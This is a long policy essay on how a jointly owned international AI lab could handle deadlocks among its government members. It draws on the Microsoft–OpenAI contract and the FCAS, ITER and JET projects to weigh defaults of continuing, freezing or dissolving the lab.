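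Under a licence, the owner might run the model on its own computers and let the licensee send it questions. The licensee could include test questions at random times to check that the owner hadn't substituted a weaker version. The owner would worry about distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one, and could limit the number of questions. But the owner could cut off access in a later dispute, so a licensee with an important use for the model would probably want its own copy of the weights.

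A trustee could hold the weights under encryption, or run the model for both members on terms they had already agreed. Any new use would need instructions from both members, which would bring back the deadlock. The trustee would also need security strong enough to keep out both members' intelligence services.

Destroying the model is the hardest outcome to verify. Inspectors can watch engineers wipe the lab's drives, but they can't search two countries for a hidden copy. A log of every copy made since training began would help only if nobody had bypassed it. Destruction also puts an honest member at a disadvantage, because that member loses the model while a dishonest one keeps a copy.

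### The Microsoft–OpenAI contract

Microsoft and OpenAI have spent years revising an agreement about who may use frontier models. The comparison with a joint international lab is imperfect because Microsoft is a shareholder and licensee, not an equal owner, and because American courts can enforce the contract. But the two companies had to decide how to share rights in a model and how to tell when AGI has arrived, and a joint lab would face both problems.

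Under the original arrangement, announced in 2019, Microsoft had commercial rights to OpenAI's pre-AGI technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the changes since then. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is too vague to settle a contract dispute. A 2023 agreement reportedly defined it instead as OpenAI systems able to generate the maximum profits due to the company's earliest investors, about $100 billion.

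In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, so an early finding would have benefited OpenAI at Microsoft's expense.

Those terms also treated the models separately from the methods used to make them. Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to "research", meaning the confidential methods OpenAI used to develop its models, would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. The models' weights, architecture and the code for running them did not count as research. Governments dividing a lab would need a similar list, because a government with the weights but not the methods can use the current model but may struggle to build the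 next one.

Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI on its own. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI had declared AGI, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. OpenAI described these limits as far above what leading models then used. A joint lab could let departing members keep the weights under a similar limit. Inspectors could check the size of a training run more easily than they could check whether engineers were using what they had learned.

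On 27 February 2026 the two companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged. Two months later they amended the contract again. OpenAI's payments now run until 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in effect. That is very probably right about the payments, but Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention AGI, the panel or what happened to the rights to research methods.

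The companies relied on an expert panel for six months, apparently without needing a ruling, and then replaced it with dates and a cap. They had other commercial reasons to renegotiate, since OpenAI also gained the freedom to sell all its products through any cloud provider. Still, two well-advised companies with a lot of money at stake chose terms that anyone can check on a calendar. The founders of a joint lab should probably do the same for its interim terms.

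Sharing the technology didn't prevent a second developer from emerging. Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, reported in June that the rewritten terms left Microsoft free to compete directly with OpenAI. Dellinger (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main*, wrote that Microsoft was setting out to reach superintelligence on its own. Microsoft might have done this under any contract, but it could prepare while it still had access to OpenAI's models.

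### Selling the data centre instead

A buy-sell clause would work better for the lab's buildings and chips than for its models. The seller can't keep a copy of a data centre, and both sides can look up what similar equipment costs. If a site has 100,000 chips and each costs $40,000 including its share of the building and power supply, the site is worth $4 billion. Many governments could pay $2 billion for the other half. Each member could take a copy of the weights and then submit a sealed bid for the site.

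The host's laws might still rule out a foreign buyer, which could let the host name a very low price. To prevent this, the founders could give the other member the right to ship its half of the chips home instead of selling them. That member would then refuse any offer below what the chips were worth to it elsewhere, less the cost of moving them. This works only if the host grants an export licence, so the member should obtain one before the chips arrive.

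The clause might also be useful even if nobody ever triggered it. In the first example, A can buy B's half for 30 if A names the price, but B can get 50 for it if B does. Neither can be sure of acting first, so both might settle for something like 40. The survey of property trusts is consistent with this, since a clause that prompts settlements would rarely be used. But as Brooks and colleagues point out, the survey doesn't show whether the owners settled or simply never needed the clause.

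The clause protects both members only if each can afford to buy the other's half. If B can raise only 20, it can't safely name a price of 50, because A might choose to sell and B couldn't pay. A could name a price just over 20, and B would have to sell because it couldn't afford to buy. The founders could prevent this by having each member set aside enough money for a buyout, which is feasible for a $4 billion data centre but hardly for a lab worth $500 billion.

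## When does a long deadlock lead members to build alone?

A member that can neither agree with its partners nor buy them out can still leave and build its own model. Its outside option is what it could achieve by doing so. If a deadlock lasts long enough, a member that has used this option only to bargain for a larger share may decide to leave and build alone.

### The condition for leaving

Suppose an agreement would be worth *V* to member A, the chance of reaching one in the next year is *p*, and waiting that year costs *c*. Going alone now is worth *O*. If A would be left with nothing when the talks failed, it should leave when

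*O* > *pV* − *c*.

If *V* is 80, *p* is 50 per cent and *c* is 10, staying is worth 30 to A, so A leaves if going alone is worth more.

Usually, though, A can talk for another year and still leave afterwards. If going alone would be worth as much then as now, staying is worth *pV* + (1 − *p*)*O* − *c*, and A should leave only when

*O* > *V* − *c*/*p*.

The threshold is now 60. Deadlocks can last for years partly because a member loses little by talking for another year if it can still leave afterwards. In a race, however, a year's delay might leave A too far behind to catch up, and the threshold falls back towards 30.

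Each missed deadline also gives A a reason to lower its estimate of *p*, the chance of agreement. If that estimate drops to 20 per cent, the threshold falls from 60 to 30, even if A could leave later on the same terms.

Working together can raise a member's payoff from building alone. Suppose member A values a model of its own at 90, building one would initially cost 80, and what A's engineers learn in the joint lab cuts that cost by a fifth each year.

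| Years in the joint lab | Cost of building alone | Value of going alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 10 |
| 1 | 64 | 26 |
| 2 | 51 | 39 |
| 3 | 41 | 49 |
| 4 | 33 | 57 |
| 5 | 26 | 64 |

If the chance of agreement stays at 50 per cent, A leaves after two years when waiting would destroy its outside option, and after five years when waiting would leave that option intact. A's partners can foresee this, so the partner with the best engineers has a reason to hide what its engineers know. Hiding that knowledge makes the joint project less useful to everyone.

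### The Franco-German-Spanish fighter

In July 2017 President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Angela Merkel launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS). It was to combine a new fighter jet with drones and a "combat cloud", a network linking aircraft and sensors. Spain joined two years later. *Why the Franco-German FCAS fighter jet project failed* (Müller and Issel, 2026) puts the latest cost estimates at €80 billion to €100 billion.

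The French company Dassault led the work on the fighter. France, Germany and Spain had agreed to split the work equally, so Airbus, which represented both Germany and Spain, had two thirds of it. Decisions effectively had to be unanimous, because they needed the consent of Dassault and of both the German and Spanish branches of Airbus (Archambault, 2026, *The Restructuring of FCAS*).

Dassault, which builds the Rafale fighter, asked for 51 per cent of the next phase and wanted to choose the subcontractors and divide the work itself. Tran (2026) reported in *From Fighter to Cloud* that Airbus accepted Dassault as prime contractor but refused to become its subcontractor. Müller and Issel cite a German broadcaster's report that Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, was reluctant to share sensitive data and patents with Airbus.

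The governments also wanted different aircraft. France needed a fighter that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier. Germany needed neither capability, but wanted long range and room for large missiles inside the aircraft. In September 2025, eight years after the launch, Trappier told a parliamentary commission that the partners still hadn't agreed on the fighter's size. Archambault blames the governments more than the companies, because only governments could decide what their air forces needed.

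The partners tried most of the steps in an escalation ladder. Political leaders had to force a compromise in 2022. In 2025 Dassault and Airbus didn't submit the bids required for the next phase, and neither officials nor ministers could settle the dispute, according to *FCAS*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute. That phase had a budget of about €5 billion and was meant to produce a flying demonstrator by 2029 or 2030 (SLDinfo's *An Update on FCAS*, 2025). The leaders missed a deadline in December, and the dispute was still unresolved after the Munich Security Conference in February.

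On 18 March 2026 Macron and the new chancellor, Friedrich Merz, met again, and the two governments agreed to try mediation one last time. Germany's budget timetable required a result by mid-April, according to Reuters' *Germany sets mid-April deadline for troubled fighter project with France* (2026). The governments appointed Laurent Collet-Billon, a former head of French arms procurement, and Frank Haun, a former chief executive of a Franco-German tank maker. The two wrote separate reports and reached different views, according to Tran's *FCAS at a Crossroads* (2026). In May, Trappier suggested that Sweden or Britain could mediate.

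Germany withdrew instead. Merz made the formal decision on 5 June and announced it at the Berlin air show on 10 June, according to Aviation Week's *Europe's Future Fighter Shifts From Deadlock To Divorce* (2026). Macron's office said Germany saw no way to put more pressure on the companies.

Neither France nor Germany had a good alternative to building the fighter together. RUSI judged that France could design a fighter but would struggle to pay for one, while Germany had the money but had not developed a fighter on its own since 1945. Staying in the joint project had nevertheless become less valuable. The war in Ukraine made each country less willing to compromise on the aircraft's design. Germany had also accepted concessions on the fighter partly to protect a joint tank project, and by 2026 its tank industry was growing fast enough that it did not need a joint project. Germany's larger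 defence budget made going alone look more feasible, and a year of missed deadlines had made agreement look very unlikely.

### What the partners have done since June

The drones and the combat cloud were due to continue. Mackenzie (2026) reported that Macron said in July the companies were still making progress on the remaining projects. Archambault is doubtful, because the partners had designed all the parts to fit one aircraft and some contracts had already expired. The German and French engine makers, MTU and Safran, had cooperated well by giving one company the front of the engine and the other the rear. They wanted to continue, but Taylor's *What's left of Franco-German defence cooperation?* lists only the drones and the cloud as continuing. The joint tank project has also ended.

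France has moved fastest. It is speeding up an upgrade of the Rafale (Newdick, *France Accelerates Rafale F5 Upgrade After Collapse Of FCAS Next-Gen Fighter Project*, 2026). It plans to start work on a prototype of the Rafale's successor in 2027 and on the production aircraft in 2029 (Lausson, *Successeur du Rafale*, 2026). Trappier says a new fighter would cost less than €50 billion, whereas an equal third of the €100 billion programme would have been about €33 billion and would have included the drones and the cloud. Tran cites a French defence researcher who thinks France can't afford to develop the fighter alone.

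Germany was still looking for a partner in November. Its defence minister, Boris Pistorius, promised a decision by the end of March 2027, according to aero.de's *Pistorius* (2026). Germany could either join Britain, Italy and Japan, whose Global Combat Air Programme aims to have a fighter in service in 2035, or pursue a new European project, perhaps with Sweden, that would deliver in the early 2040s. The Financial Times reported that Italy's defence minister wanted to offer Germany only observer status. Italy denied this, but Linnemann (2026), in *Kampfjet-Nachfolge*, questions the denial. Spain's defence companies have offered their government an alternative for around 2040, according to Reuters' *Airbus, Indra, others offer Spain alternative to FCAS fighter jet project*.

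Germany could leave within days, but it will have taken more than nine months just to choose what to do next.

### The split of 1985

France had left a joint fighter project before. In the early 1980s it was planning a fighter with Britain, West Germany, Italy and Spain, but it wanted a lighter aircraft that could fly from carriers, and it wanted Dassault to lead the design. In August 1985 Britain, West Germany and Italy decided to go ahead without France, and Spain joined them the next month.

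France's outside option was unusually good because Dassault was already building a demonstrator, which flew in July 1986, eleven months after the split. The Rafale entered service in 2001, two years before the other countries' Eurofighter, but France had to pay for its development alone and didn't win an export order until 2015. Chatham House's *The FCAS fighter jet looks like it's dead* (2026) counts Sweden's Gripen as a third competing European design of that period and warns that Europe is about to repeat the mistake.

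The Rafale's success probably made the second exit easier. In September 2025 Trappier said that France could build the new fighter alone if talks failed (Army Recognition, *France Ready to Build FCAS Next-Generation Fighter Alone*, 2025), and Dassault's record made his claim believable.

### Two fusion experiments that stayed together

The partners in the ITER fusion project disagreed for about as long over where to build it. In December 2003 the EU, Russia and China supported Cadarache in France, while Japan, the United States and South Korea supported Rokkasho in Japan. In November 2004 EU ministers authorised the European Commission to go ahead at Cadarache without Japan if necessary.

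The EU paired this threat with compensation. In May 2005, before either side had formally given up its site, the EU and Japan agreed on what the host would give the other. On 28 June the partners chose Cadarache. Japan received a fifth of the research posts while paying about a tenth of the cost. It also received extra contracts and the right to propose the first director-general. The EU agreed to pay half the cost of related research facilities in Japan, some of them at Rokkasho.

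In the 1970s European governments had a similar dispute over the Joint European Torus (JET), an earlier fusion experiment. Engineers finished the design in 1975, but ministers spent two years arguing over the site, eventually narrowing the choice to Culham in England and Garching in West Germany. By then, members of the design team had begun to leave. On 18 October 1977 German commandos, with help from two British soldiers, freed the hostages on a hijacked Lufthansa plane in Mogadishu. A week later the ministers chose Culham by majority vote. Accounts often credit German gratitude for the British help, though the risk of losing the team must also have mattered.

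| Dispute | Compensation | Going alone | Outside events | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European fighter, 1985 | Shares of the work, but not design leadership | France had a demonstrator under way | None that helped | France left |
| FCAS, 2017–26 | A joint tank, until Germany stopped needing it | Hard to afford for France, untried for Germany | War in Ukraine; larger German budget | Joint fighter ended |
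| JET site, 1975–77 | Little | Expensive, with no military need to hurry | Mogadishu rescue | Culham |
| ITER site, 2003–05 | Jobs, contracts, a senior post and research facilities | Possible for the EU, but with fewer partners | None decisive | Cadarache |

Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but the kind of disagreement seems to matter as much as what a member would lose by leaving. Members choose a site only once, and the loser still gets a share of the same machine. Dassault and Airbus were arguing over who would keep the ability to design fighters, and Archambault notes that either would have felt its loss for decades. It's hard to pay a company or a country enough to give up that ability. The two fusion projects also had no rival about to overtake them, so they lost less by waiting than an AI lab would.

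### Which members could build AI alone?

In late 2026, whether a long deadlock leads members to build alone depends mostly on computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked was in the United States and about 15 per cent was in China.

| Possible members | What they control | Could they train a leading model alone? |
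|---|---|---|
| United States | The leading AI companies, their staff and most of the chips | Yes |
| China | Strong AI companies, its own chip makers and plentiful electricity | Very probably, though export controls limit its supply of the best chips |
| Britain, France, Germany, Canada | Good researchers and smaller amounts of computing | Not soon; perhaps as a group after several years of heavy spending |
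| Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | Machines, materials and memory that chip makers need | No, but they could slow down others |

The new European lab, EFAI, shows how large the gap is. If it spent an initial €1 billion entirely on chips, leaving nothing for staff, it could buy fewer than 30,000 at the $40,000 per chip assumed earlier for a complete site. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP on those chips would take about thirteen months. EFAI will also have access to public computers, which would shorten the run, but leading companies can spend far more.

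Membership of a joint lab would narrow smaller members' gap in skills faster than their gap in chips. If the computing needed to match a given model keeps falling threefold a year, a member that had learned the lab's methods could match a 10²⁷ FLOP model two years later in about 13 days on 100,000 chips. A member that left with a copy of the weights could start from that model immediately. Either way, the model would be old, and catching up with the newest would still require enormous data centres. Membership would therefore help smaller members leave with something useful, though it might not make them more competitive.

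The United States could leave much more easily than Germany left FCAS. American companies already have the staff and machines, so the government might only have to let them resume training. The companies might also push the government to leave. Chatham House concludes from FCAS that governments have few ways to make a company cooperate when it prefers to work alone.

### Would a ban on outside training survive?

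Forethought's plan has members stop training frontier models outside the joint project. Non-members that refuse to stop would lose access to AI-related trade. This makes building alone less attractive, because a member that leaves to build its own model risks losing that trade too. In a short dispute, that risk could be enough to keep every member in the project.

A long freeze would give members much more reason to break the ban. If the joint lab stopped training, they would have given up their own programmes and would be getting nothing new in return, while any outsider kept working. Waiting would become harder to justify each month. The United States or China could also break the ban without much fear of punishment, as India's refusal to follow the Indus rulings suggests. A smaller member that depends on imported chips would find it harder to break the ban, since the others could cut off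 its supply.

The drafters would have to decide whether the ban lapses when the lab stops working. If it does, a government that wants to build alone can free itself by causing a deadlock. If it doesn't, a government that wants to stop AI development can block the lab and leave everyone else with no lawful way to train a frontier model. A ban that stays in force protects better against a race, but a great power seems unlikely to obey it for long if it thinks a rival outside the agreement is catching up.

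### Does threatening to leave help?

One view is that a credible threat to leave breaks deadlocks. Forethought wants America's allies to use such threats to get any share in the project. They could refuse to supply chip-making equipment, bar their citizens from working on American AI, or threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI". Forethought argues that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the allies would be asking for so little that the United States could easily concede it. The EU's conduct over ITER supports the view that threats to leave break deadlocks, at least when a threat comes with an attractive offer.

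The opposing view is that such threats start a race. A government can't convincingly threaten to build its own model without chips, engineers and a plan, and once it has those, it has begun a rival programme. Its partners will probably prepare in turn. RUSI notes that two months after Trappier said France could build a fighter alone, Germany revealed a national structure for its industry to use if FCAS failed. Each side's preparations made its threat more believable but also made leaving easier, and neither side gave way.

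A second fighter programme mainly wastes money, but a second AI programme also reduces the time available for safety tests. If A is three months ahead of B, A can delay a model by at most three months without losing its lead, and B has a strong incentive to skip tests to catch up. Forethought values a joint project largely because a monopoly would avoid this pressure, yet carrying out some of the threats it lists, such as racing faster and cutting corners, would create the same pressure.

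Some threats carry less risk than others. If the Netherlands carried out a threat to withhold chip-making machines, it would slow AI development, whereas a European crash programme would speed it up. A cautious member should therefore prefer threats to withhold something its partners need. Countries that supply equipment can make such threats, but members that contribute only money are much less able to, because the United States could replace their funding.

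## Should a deadlocked AI lab continue, freeze or dissolve?

A member's decision to stay in a deadlocked lab or leave to build alone depends partly on what the lab does while the members argue. Cautious governments get less and less out of staying if training continues, as do ambitious ones if it stops. Any default lets some member gain by stalling, so the founders have to decide which member that should be and how much it can gain.

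### Continuation

If a deadlocked lab continues by default, no member can halt it by withholding consent. A government with that power over a frontier lab could demand major concessions in return for its consent, including some that have nothing to do with AI. Continuing also lets the lab keep pace with its rivals. Bostrom's proposal would work roughly this way, since the company would carry on while its foreign shareholders disagreed. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, makes the competitive argument more broadly, warning that an American pause without China would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes and disputes this view.

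The main objection to continuation is that A, the member that wants to move faster, gains by stalling. If the members have authorised a year of training, A can reject every proposal for stricter tests and keep training until the year is up. Supporters of continuation can reply that the founders control how much A gains, because only authorised work continues. If the lab authorises training in blocks of 30 days, A gains at most 30 days. But B then gets a chance to stop the run every 30 days, much as it would under a freeze. The length of each authorisation may therefore matter more than whether the founders call their default continuation or a freeze.

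### Freeze

The argument for a freeze is that the lab can reverse it. The lab can resume a paused training run, but it can't recall published weights or be sure of regaining control of an escaped model. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction justifies a halt that could last decades. Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that even people who doubt this danger should want an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to halt AI development if governments decide to.

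Many people in the industry now want something similar. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). On 12 September, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). But wanting to be able to slow down is a weaker position than wanting a lab to stop whenever its owners disagree.

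A pause also reduces total danger only if the lab uses it for safety research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of running a powerful model, which adds up month by month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one. A pause postpones that move, but the models already in use stay dangerous throughout.

In Gan's scenario, a lab that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the danger about every 2.9 months, so a 90-day freeze would halve it roughly once. The most capable model would need almost six halvings to meet a risk limit of about 1 per cent a month. Gan took the scenario from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If the estimate is roughly right, a short freeze would reduce the danger but wouldn't make the next model safe.

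The usual objection to a freeze is that rivals advance in the meantime. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The AI Futures Project, whose figures Gan uses, thinks it would take about a year.

The case for a freeze depends on who is outside the lab. Roussel and colleagues model two states that each either race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause, with no risk. When the two are nearly level and fear losing more than catastrophe, both race. When one is well ahead and worried about catastrophe, it may pause while the other, less worried, races to overtake it. If both are worried enough, each pauses out of self-interest. The model understates the risk of pausing because it ignores the danger from AI systems already in use, but it seems right that the size of the gap between the states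 matters. A freeze would be easiest to sustain in a lab that included all the leading developers or was far ahead of the rest. A freeze at EFAI, by contrast, would do nothing to slow the leading American and Chinese companies.

Freezing would do a deadlocked lab less harm if its rivals slowed down too. The September statements make a wider slowdown a little more likely, but *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition as obstacles. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) adds that some technology leaders resent the suggestion that their companies can't ensure safety on their own.

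A freeze also rewards a member that wants a halt, which can stall by finding fault with every safety test. Supporters of a freeze can reply that if someone must gain by stalling, it should be the side whose mistakes the lab can correct later. That is a good answer for a pause of three months but a worse one for a pause of three years, because by then the engineers may have left, rivals may have overtaken the lab, and some patients may have died of diseases that better models could have helped cure.

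### Dissolution

The case for dissolution comes mostly from company lawyers, who expect owners to settle to avoid such a severe last step. Dissolution also frees members from a policy they can neither change nor lawfully ignore.

The main objection to dissolution is that it can leave several frontier developers in place of one. Forethought thinks even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable, and dissolution would permanently end the monopoly that makes such pauses possible. If each developer ran the 15 per cent risk that Roussel and colleagues attach to racing, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 28 per cent with two developers and 39 per cent with three. Developers that use similar methods would probably make similar mistakes, so the real increase would be smaller.

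A member that hosts the data centre and already has a copy of the weights may be content to see the lab dissolve, so supporters of dissolution can't assume that the members would always prevent it. The founders could make dissolution less dangerous by keeping the weights sealed and the limits on outside training in force afterward, but the threat of it would then be less likely to make members compromise.

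Dissolution looks like a poor default for a dispute over one training run. It makes more sense after years of deadlock, with long notice, when the lab would otherwise exist only on paper.

### What a freeze would stop

"Freeze" can mean anything from delaying one training run to locking the building. Stopping each activity has different drawbacks, so the last column lists a separate suggested default for each.

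| Activity | What stopping it costs | Can the lab undo the stop? | Default that would suit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run in progress | Idle chips, and any work since the last checkpoint | Yes | Continue to an agreed checkpoint, then stop |
| Larger new run | Time, while rivals advance | Yes, but it can't recover the time | Do not start |
| Internal use | Slower research, because models write code and run experiments | Yes | Keep existing uses; allow no new ones |
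| Public release | Revenue, and benefits to users | Yes, though customers may have left | Keep existing services; release nothing new |
| Safety research | Much of the benefit of pausing | Yes, but it can't recover the time | Continue |
| Security | Possible theft of the weights | Not after a theft | Continue |
| Payroll | Staff leave | Slowly, by hiring again | Continue |

Pausing a training run is technically simple, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, and most of the delay would come from getting permission. But after the main training, engineers usually train the model further to improve its skills and make it safer. A ban on all training would stop that work too, even the correction of a dangerous fault in a model that customers already use.

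Internal use is harder to define. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the Board could approve a model for some internal purposes and not others, and should vote separately before the model gets access to new systems or data. A freeze could use the same list of approved uses. A model that already checks code would go on checking it, but nobody could connect it to the internet or put it in charge of experiments.

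Safety research causes the most trouble in a freeze, because it uses the same chips and often the same methods as work on stronger models. A researcher who trains a small model to study deception may also learn how to train a better large one. If A wanted to evade the freeze, it could call its experiments safety research. The founders could allow only training runs below a certain size, but improved methods would let A do more within that limit each year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel should revise such limits regularly, lowering them when developers reach the same performance with less computing. In a joint lab, the panel would need the power to do this during a deadlock, because otherwise the members would deadlock over the limit as well.

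### What six months would cost

Suppose rivals' computing capacity doubles every nine months, while a frozen lab adds nothing for six. Its capacity relative to theirs falls to

2^(−6/9) ≈ 0.63,

or about 63 per cent of what it was. The nine-month figure is Epoch AI's estimate for the new computing power sold each quarter, not the total in use. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth of total capacity at 2.6-fold in a year, which gives nearly the same answer. The leading companies have grown faster than that. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025.

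| What grows | Growth in a year | Frozen lab's relative position after six months |
|---|---|---|
| New AI computing power sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 63% |
| Total AI computing capacity | 2.6-fold | 62% |
| OpenAI's capacity, 2024 and 2025 | 4-fold | 50% |
| Computing used to train frontier language models, since 2020 | 5-fold | 45% |

Halting only final training runs could disrupt the lab much less than freezing all its work, because it could keep buying chips and running experiments. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing served users in 2025, and that most of its research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If a joint lab divided its computing the same way, a freeze on final runs would affect less than a quarter of it.

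New chips would also help the lab make up time afterwards. In Gan's model, a lab that halts capability research for six months returns to it with more computing power. Suppose that capacity doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of the computing used. A lab that pauses for the first six months of an 18-month programme, then returns to its usual pattern, finishes about 2.4 months late. If it pauses after a year instead, it finishes about 4.4 months late, because it loses months when it would have worked faster. The lab can't make up time this way if the deadlock also blocks its budget for chips.

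A halt could also set a lab back further than the table suggests, because rivals improve their methods as well as buying chips. If the computing needed for a given result keeps falling by two-thirds a year, rivals' effective capacity, counting both chips and methods, grows 7.8-fold a year. A lab that bought no chips and neither found nor copied better methods would fall to 36 per cent of its former position relative to rivals in six months. Its older models would also help less with research than rivals' newer ones.

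A frozen lab would also keep paying for computing it wasn't using. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If a joint lab spent at that rate and used half its computing for research, it would pay about $5 billion for research capacity during a 90-day freeze. It could recover some of the value by using the chips for safety research or to serve customers.

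The lab could wait longer before rivals caught up if it started with a large lead. Forethought wants its project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise carry out. If rivals' runs grow fivefold a year, a threefold lead lasts about eight months and a tenfold lead about seventeen.

### Mixing the defaults

A separate default for each activity, as in the table above, looks better than one rule for the whole lab, because it lets guards and safety researchers keep working without also letting a member start a larger training run. However, members will argue about which activity something counts as. Member A would call a new run the second half of an old one, and Member B would call a software update a release. A list of numbered projects, each with a compute limit, would settle more of these arguments than a careful definition of "training".

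The founders could also vary the default over time. A short continuation followed by a freeze gives negotiators a few weeks before anything stops, so a minor misunderstanding needn't interrupt a training run. A freeze that ends unless members renew it suits a dispute that new evidence might settle, such as results from a two-month safety test. But a member that wants to move faster can refuse to renew the freeze.

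In a lab with many members, each renewal of a freeze could require more support. One member could impose a freeze for 30 days, members with a third of the votes could extend it to 60, and a majority could extend it to 90. This would stop one worried government from holding up the lab for long, but allow a longer freeze when many members share the worry. Hastings-Woodhouse's rule that longer pauses need more senior approval is similar.

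Finally, the default could alternate between the two camps, so that one deadlock led to continuation and the next to a freeze. This would be easy to abuse, though it sounds fair. If the next deadlock would lead to a freeze, A could start a dispute over something trivial, such as parking spaces, to use up the freeze and make continuation the default for the dispute it cares about. Drawing lots after each deadlock begins would prevent this, if both governments would accept a random choice.

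### Ninety days of deadlock

Suppose two members, A and B, own a lab equally. They deadlock over a worrying test result 50 days into a 120-day training run, with A wanting to move quickly and B wanting to halt. Their agreement lets authorised work continue for 30 days, then freezes large training runs for 60 days. The freeze then ends unless both members renew it.

| Day of the deadlock | Training run | Who gains by waiting |
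|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | Goes from day 50 to day 80 of its 120 days | A |
| 31–90 | Stopped, while safety tests continue | B at first; A as the end approaches |
| 91–130 | Resumes and finishes, unless both members renewed the freeze | A |

Without the dispute, the run would have finished on day 70. If neither side gives way, it finishes on day 130, so B gets only a 60-day delay. A would reject any deal that delayed the run longer, unless B offered something else in return. If the freeze instead lasted until both members agreed to lift it, B could wait indefinitely and A would get only its extra 30 days. The last stage of a staged default matters most because a patient member can wait for it.

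A could exploit the 30 days of continuation by prolonging the talks until the run had only 30 days left, then admitting that they had failed, so that the run finished before the freeze began. It could also add chips. On day 1 the run still needs 70 days of work, which a little over twice as many chips could do in 30 days if the work divided evenly. To prevent this, the agreement should limit continuing work to the amount of computing already planned for each day.

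B could exploit the freeze by starting another dispute as soon as it ended. Each dispute would allow 30 days of training and then stop training for 60. The run would finish on day 190 instead of day 130, and B could do the same to every later run. The founders could allow each member only one freeze per run unless that member produced new evidence of danger. B might also time the dispute so that the run's budget or approval expired during the freeze, and then refuse to renew it. To prevent that, a freeze should extend every approval the run depends on by the length of the freeze.

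### Who certifies the deadlock?

All these dates depend on when the deadlock officially begins, so whoever can declare it has considerable power. If either member can declare a deadlock alone, B will do so whenever it wants a freeze. If both must agree, A will keep insisting that the talks are going well. The lab's director knows the facts but may need both governments' votes to keep the job.

A rule based on time, such as two failed votes thirty days apart, removes most of this discretion. But A could change a few words in the motion and claim the second vote was about something new. A standing umpire, of the kind that could break tied votes, would have to decide whether the two motions were the same in substance and whether B's evidence for another freeze was new. If the umpire gave no answer within 48 hours, the result of the two votes would stand.

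An emergency halt shouldn't have to wait for a certificate. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises, though, that a staff member could use this power to sabotage a run. Staff could instead send a request to the project's compliance and risk teams, which would have to review it quickly. That would guard better against sabotage but delay the halt if a model were escaping. For a joint lab, it seems better to let staff halt a run immediately but require senior approval to extend the halt beyond the first hour, provided that one government's appointees can't give the approval alone.

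The certificate also has to take effect in the lab's hardware. Al Ramiah and colleagues include offline licensing among their proposed controls, under which a chip needs a fresh licence to keep working. They accept that some of the hardware they describe isn't ready to use. If it were, the rules for issuing licences could override the written default. A lab whose chips needed a new licence from both A and B every month would freeze within a month of either refusing, even if its founding agreement provided for it to continue.
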